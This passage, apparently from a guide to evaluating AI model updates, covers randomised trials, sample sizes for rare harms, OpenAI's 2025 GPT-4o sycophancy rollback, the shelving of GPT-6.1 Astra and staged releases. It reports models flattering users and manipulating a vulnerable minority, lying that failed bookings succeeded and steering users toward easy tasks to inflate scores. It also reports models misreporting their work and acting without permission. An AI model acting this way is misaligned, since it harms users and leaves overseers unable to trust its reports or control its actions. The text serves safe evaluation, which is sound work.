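The lottery removes confounding because nothing about a user influences which policy that user gets. If a coin toss had chosen between actions A and B in the support system's log, each action would have had about the same share of hard cases, whether or not anyone recorded difficulty. About 500 requests per action would then have given an 80% chance of detecting that B was better. The groups would still differ slightly in difficulty by chance, but the standard error accounts for that.

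The owner should assign each user, rather than each message, to a policy so that nobody switches policies halfway through a problem. The comparison should include everyone assigned to each policy, even those who stopped using it. If the candidate policy's unhappiest users leave, the remaining users will give it a higher average rating.

### What random assignment leaves open

Random assignment does not fix a poor score, so the refund agent would probably win a trial based on ratings.

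A short trial can make a change look better or worse than it is. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), which examines trials of language models whose users change their behaviour, discusses novelty effects, where people react to a change because it is new. It also points out that users may need time to discover what a better model can do, so a trial that ends early may miss a real improvement.

The same paper describes a way for a model to raise its average success rate without getting better. If it suggests easy follow-up tasks, or responds in ways that discourage hard ones, its users will send easier requests. Suppose the incumbent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and half its tasks are hard, so it averages 65%. The candidate is two points worse on both kinds, but only 30% of its tasks are hard, so it averages 73% and appears eight points better.

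*When Both Sides Adapt* recommends estimating performance separately for each important kind of request. This would reveal the candidate's weakness here, but the separate comparisons lose some of the protection of random assignment, because users chose their requests after being assigned. For example, the people who still send hard tasks to the candidate may be unusually skilled. The owner can check by running both policies on the same stored requests, and can treat a fall in the share of hard tasks as a result in its own right.

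Comparing randomly assigned users is also reliable only if one user's policy does not affect another user. If both groups share human staff and the candidate passes more requests to them, the queue gets longer for everyone, so the trial understates the delay the candidate causes. A shared memory causes a similar problem if the incumbent reads records that the candidate wrote. The owner could instead assign whole shops to each policy, each shop with its own staff and memory, but then each shop counts as only one observation.

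### Rare harms need very large groups

Suppose a serious harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations under the incumbent, and the candidate doubles that rate. For rare events, the number of conversations needed in each group is approximately:

n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. With a one-sided error level of 5% and 80% power, the formula gives about 185,000 conversations per group. A trial with 5,000 per group would probably not detect the doubling, because even at the doubled rate there is a 37% chance that no harm occurs in the candidate's group.

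The required sample is often larger. If reviewers find only half of the harmful conversations, it rises to about 370,000 conversations per group. It also rises if the harms cluster among a few users, because their conversations are not independent. These harms can be detected in a trial only after they happen. In 185,000 conversations, the candidate would cause about 37 serious harms, compared with 18 or 19 under the incumbent.

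A targeted test needs far fewer conversations than a trial if the owner knows where the harm occurs. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 involves a person in crisis, and all the serious harm happens in those conversations. The incumbent handles 20% of them badly and the candidate 40%, which gives the same overall rates as before. About 65 simulated crisis conversations for each policy would give 80% power to detect the difference. The trial is still useful for finding harms that nobody thought to simulate, provided somebody checks for them.

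### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI explained the problem briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and more fully on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

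The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model generally did well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though their concerns were more about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no release test for it. It decided to launch because of the positive signals from users.

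The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives) to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

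OpenAI's accounts do not support every part of the story equally well.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Trial users seemed to like the update | OpenAI's statement, without figures |
| The released model was more sycophantic | OpenAI's observation after the release |
| The ratings reward contributed to this | OpenAI's early assessment; it published no comparison with a model trained without that reward |
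| The combined changes weakened the main reward, which had held sycophancy in check | OpenAI's belief, on the same basis |
| The update caused higher ratings | Inference; it requires random assignment and a difference larger than chance, and OpenAI gives details of neither |
| A longer trial would have caught the problem | Speculation |

Even if the update caused higher ratings, that would not show that it served users better. Thumbs ratings were one of the measures in OpenAI's A/B tests and had also become a training reward, so the tests partly measured whether training had raised the score it was meant to raise. OpenAI concluded that its tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

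The programmer Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, argued that the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the expert testers. That seems right with hindsight, but OpenAI does not say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Suppose 10% of updates have a serious fault, and testers object to 80% of the faulty ones and 30% of the rest. An objection then raises the probability of a fault from 10% to about 23%. That is too low to justify rejecting every update testers object to, but high enough to justify delaying the release until someone has tested the specific concern.

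OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, an early trial for volunteers, better A/B tests and clearer release notes. OpenAI had already said in its first account that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Training on users' ratings

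Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how such training could go wrong. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users talked to the model as if it were a therapist, and some rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use.

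The model learned to encourage these users within a few rounds of training. When only 2% of the users rated answers this way, it learned to recognise them from details they gave about themselves and still behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were then no different from the original model's.

A trial with real users would include this minority, but they would rate harmful answers higher than good ones. If 2% of users rate them 40 points higher, the average rating rises by 0.8 points, and the harmful change looks like a small improvement. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious answers to the kinds of conversation used in training, because general tests may not contain the details that trigger the behaviour.

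The researchers' fixes did not work reliably. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. In another setting, the model told customers that a failed booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered out conversations that a second model judged harmful, the first stopped lying and learned to talk customers out of booking, which is harder to detect.

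These experiments used simulated users, whose ratings the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. The experiments show that training can teach a model to find and exploit a small group of users, but not how often real ratings would lead to this. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour, though all the models tested are now old.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a later randomised trial with real users, in which three versions of a model each answered at least a million prompts. Two of the versions had been trained partly on a prediction of whether users would react with a heart. The more weight this prediction had in training, the more hearts the model received, but the version trained with the most weight on it also began to end conversations unnecessarily.

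*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in commercial use, suggests a possible reason. Users of these models tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. A model trained on these ratings could therefore learn to associate goodbyes with approval. Users also often skipped rating a clarifying question and rated the final answer instead, so the models that predicted ratings gave higher scores to long answers than to questions.

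The predictions at first looked reliable because they largely agreed with the ordinary reward model about which chat models were better. After an experiment in training directly on them failed, the developers kept them only as an extra score for ranking sampled answers. Agreement between two scores before training is therefore weak evidence that they will still agree after training has raised one of them.

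Another approach, used in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), is to predict several user behaviours over different periods instead of a single reaction. If one of them rises for a bad reason, developers can identify it and change the reward for that behaviour alone. This makes some faults easier to find, but developers still have to decide which behaviours are good for users.

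### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The company's head of safety said the model had fallen short in tests of whether it follows human intent. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

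The model was better in other ways. *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Mint's copy of the Journal's report, adds that it could complete harder tasks without help and was less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a task was done. The head of safety described a trade-off between staying within permitted limits and persisting when a task gets difficult. If an acceptance rule used one combined score, gains in persistence could offset unauthorised actions, so the two need separate thresholds.

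OpenAI gave more weight to good ratings than to a vague objection in the GPT-4o case. With GPT-6.1 Astra, it found measured declines in two specific behaviours before the public used the model, and gave them more weight than better performance on tasks. But the reports give no scores or thresholds, so an outsider cannot tell how large the declines were or whether OpenAI had fixed its limits in advance. A series of security incidents that summer had also given the company reason for caution. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later confirmed that the company had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

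Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI would investigate the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the shelved model's faults. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

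### A staged release

An owner can limit the damage from a bad decision by releasing a candidate in stages. In an invented example, a large retailer's support agent handles 20,000 conversations a day, and one in 10,000 causes serious harm, such as revealing a customer's address. The retailer writes down the numbers in its release plan before the first stage.

| Stage | Who gets the candidate | Condition for moving on | Trigger for reversal |
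|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Experts and volunteers, one week | People who agreed to test it | Someone has tested or resolved every written objection | Any serious harm |
| 2. Small random group, 20 days | 5% of users | No limit on harm exceeded | Sixth serious harm |
| 3. Full trial, 19 days | 50% of users | Useful gain shown; upper 95% bound on the rise in serious harms below 1 per 10,000 | Any harm far outside the expected range |
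| 4. Release, six months | 95% of users | Long-term measures hold up | Decline against the remaining 5% |

Volunteers differ from other users, so the first stage can reveal faults but provides little evidence about average performance. The same is true when a company releases a model to selected customers first. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI initially limited that model to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities. This may reduce harm, but the businesses are not a random sample of later users.

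Internal use can also be risky if the candidate is an agent with access to tools. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that a model must now pass an alignment test before employees may use it. A later OpenAI account describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

The experts in the first stage should write down their objections before they see any ratings, and describe the behaviour that worries them. An objection like "It feels slightly off" could then become a test, made up of requests where a good answer has to disagree with the user. If nobody can turn the objection into a test, the retailer can keep the candidate in the small group for longer and have the experts read more of its conversations.

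In the second stage, the candidate handles about 20,000 conversations, so the retailer would expect two serious harms if the rate of harm had not changed. Six or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Because the count can only go up, the retailer can check it after every conversation without adding false alarms, whereas checking an ordinary p-value that often would add them. A trigger of six harms would almost certainly catch a tenfold rise in the rate, but would catch a doubling only about 22% of the time.

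The third stage, with 190,000 conversations in each group, is large enough to test for a doubling of the rate of harm. A candidate that causes no additional harm would meet this condition about 92% of the time, and one that doubles the rate would meet it at most about 5% of the time.

The retailer could expose fewer people to the candidate by using unequal groups. If 95% of users stayed on the incumbent, detecting a doubling would take roughly 90,000 conversations with the candidate instead of 185,000. But it would also take about 1.7 million conversations with the incumbent, so the trial would last three months at 20,000 conversations a day.

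In the final stage, a random 5% of users stay on the old policy so that the retailer can measure effects that take months to appear, such as lost trust. For example, if 60% of customers normally return within six months, about 3,900 customers on the old policy and 74,000 on the new one would give 80% power to detect a fall of two percentage points. If the same group stays on the old policy through several updates, the retailer can also measure the updates' combined effect, including losses small enough for each update to pass its own test. The retailer should end the comparison early if the old policy turns out to be dangerous.

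When the previous policy is easy to restore, the retailer should require less evidence to reverse a change than to accept one, because it can retest a candidate that it withdrew by mistake. Someone on duty needs the authority to reverse the change without waiting for the team that proposed it.

### Restoring the incumbent and what reversal cannot undo

The owner can return to the old policy quickly only if it still works. This means keeping its model weights, prompt, tools and settings, and practising the switch before the release. OpenAI took about a day to fully roll back GPT-4o because it had to keep the service stable, and it used a prompt change as a stopgap.

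If the retailer restores the old model but leaves the candidate's records in a shared memory, the old model may copy the refund habit that caused the reversal. The retailer should save a copy of the memory before each stage and label every new record with the policy that wrote it. The labels also help keep the candidate's conversations out of later training data.

Reversing a policy change affects only what the system does next. The first users of the GPT-4o update had it for about four days before the rollback began, and restoring the old version could not undo any impulsive decisions the update had encouraged. A shop cannot make a customer's address private again after its agent has revealed it, and may be unable to recover refunds the agent gave. Customers may also have learned to expect refunds, so the restored policy could get lower ratings than it did before the trial.

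For this reason, the early stages should restrict actions that are hard to reverse. The retailer could have staff approve large refunds, hold outgoing emails for an hour and prevent the candidate from deleting records. These restrictions change the policy under test, so lifting them creates a new candidate, which should start again with a small group.
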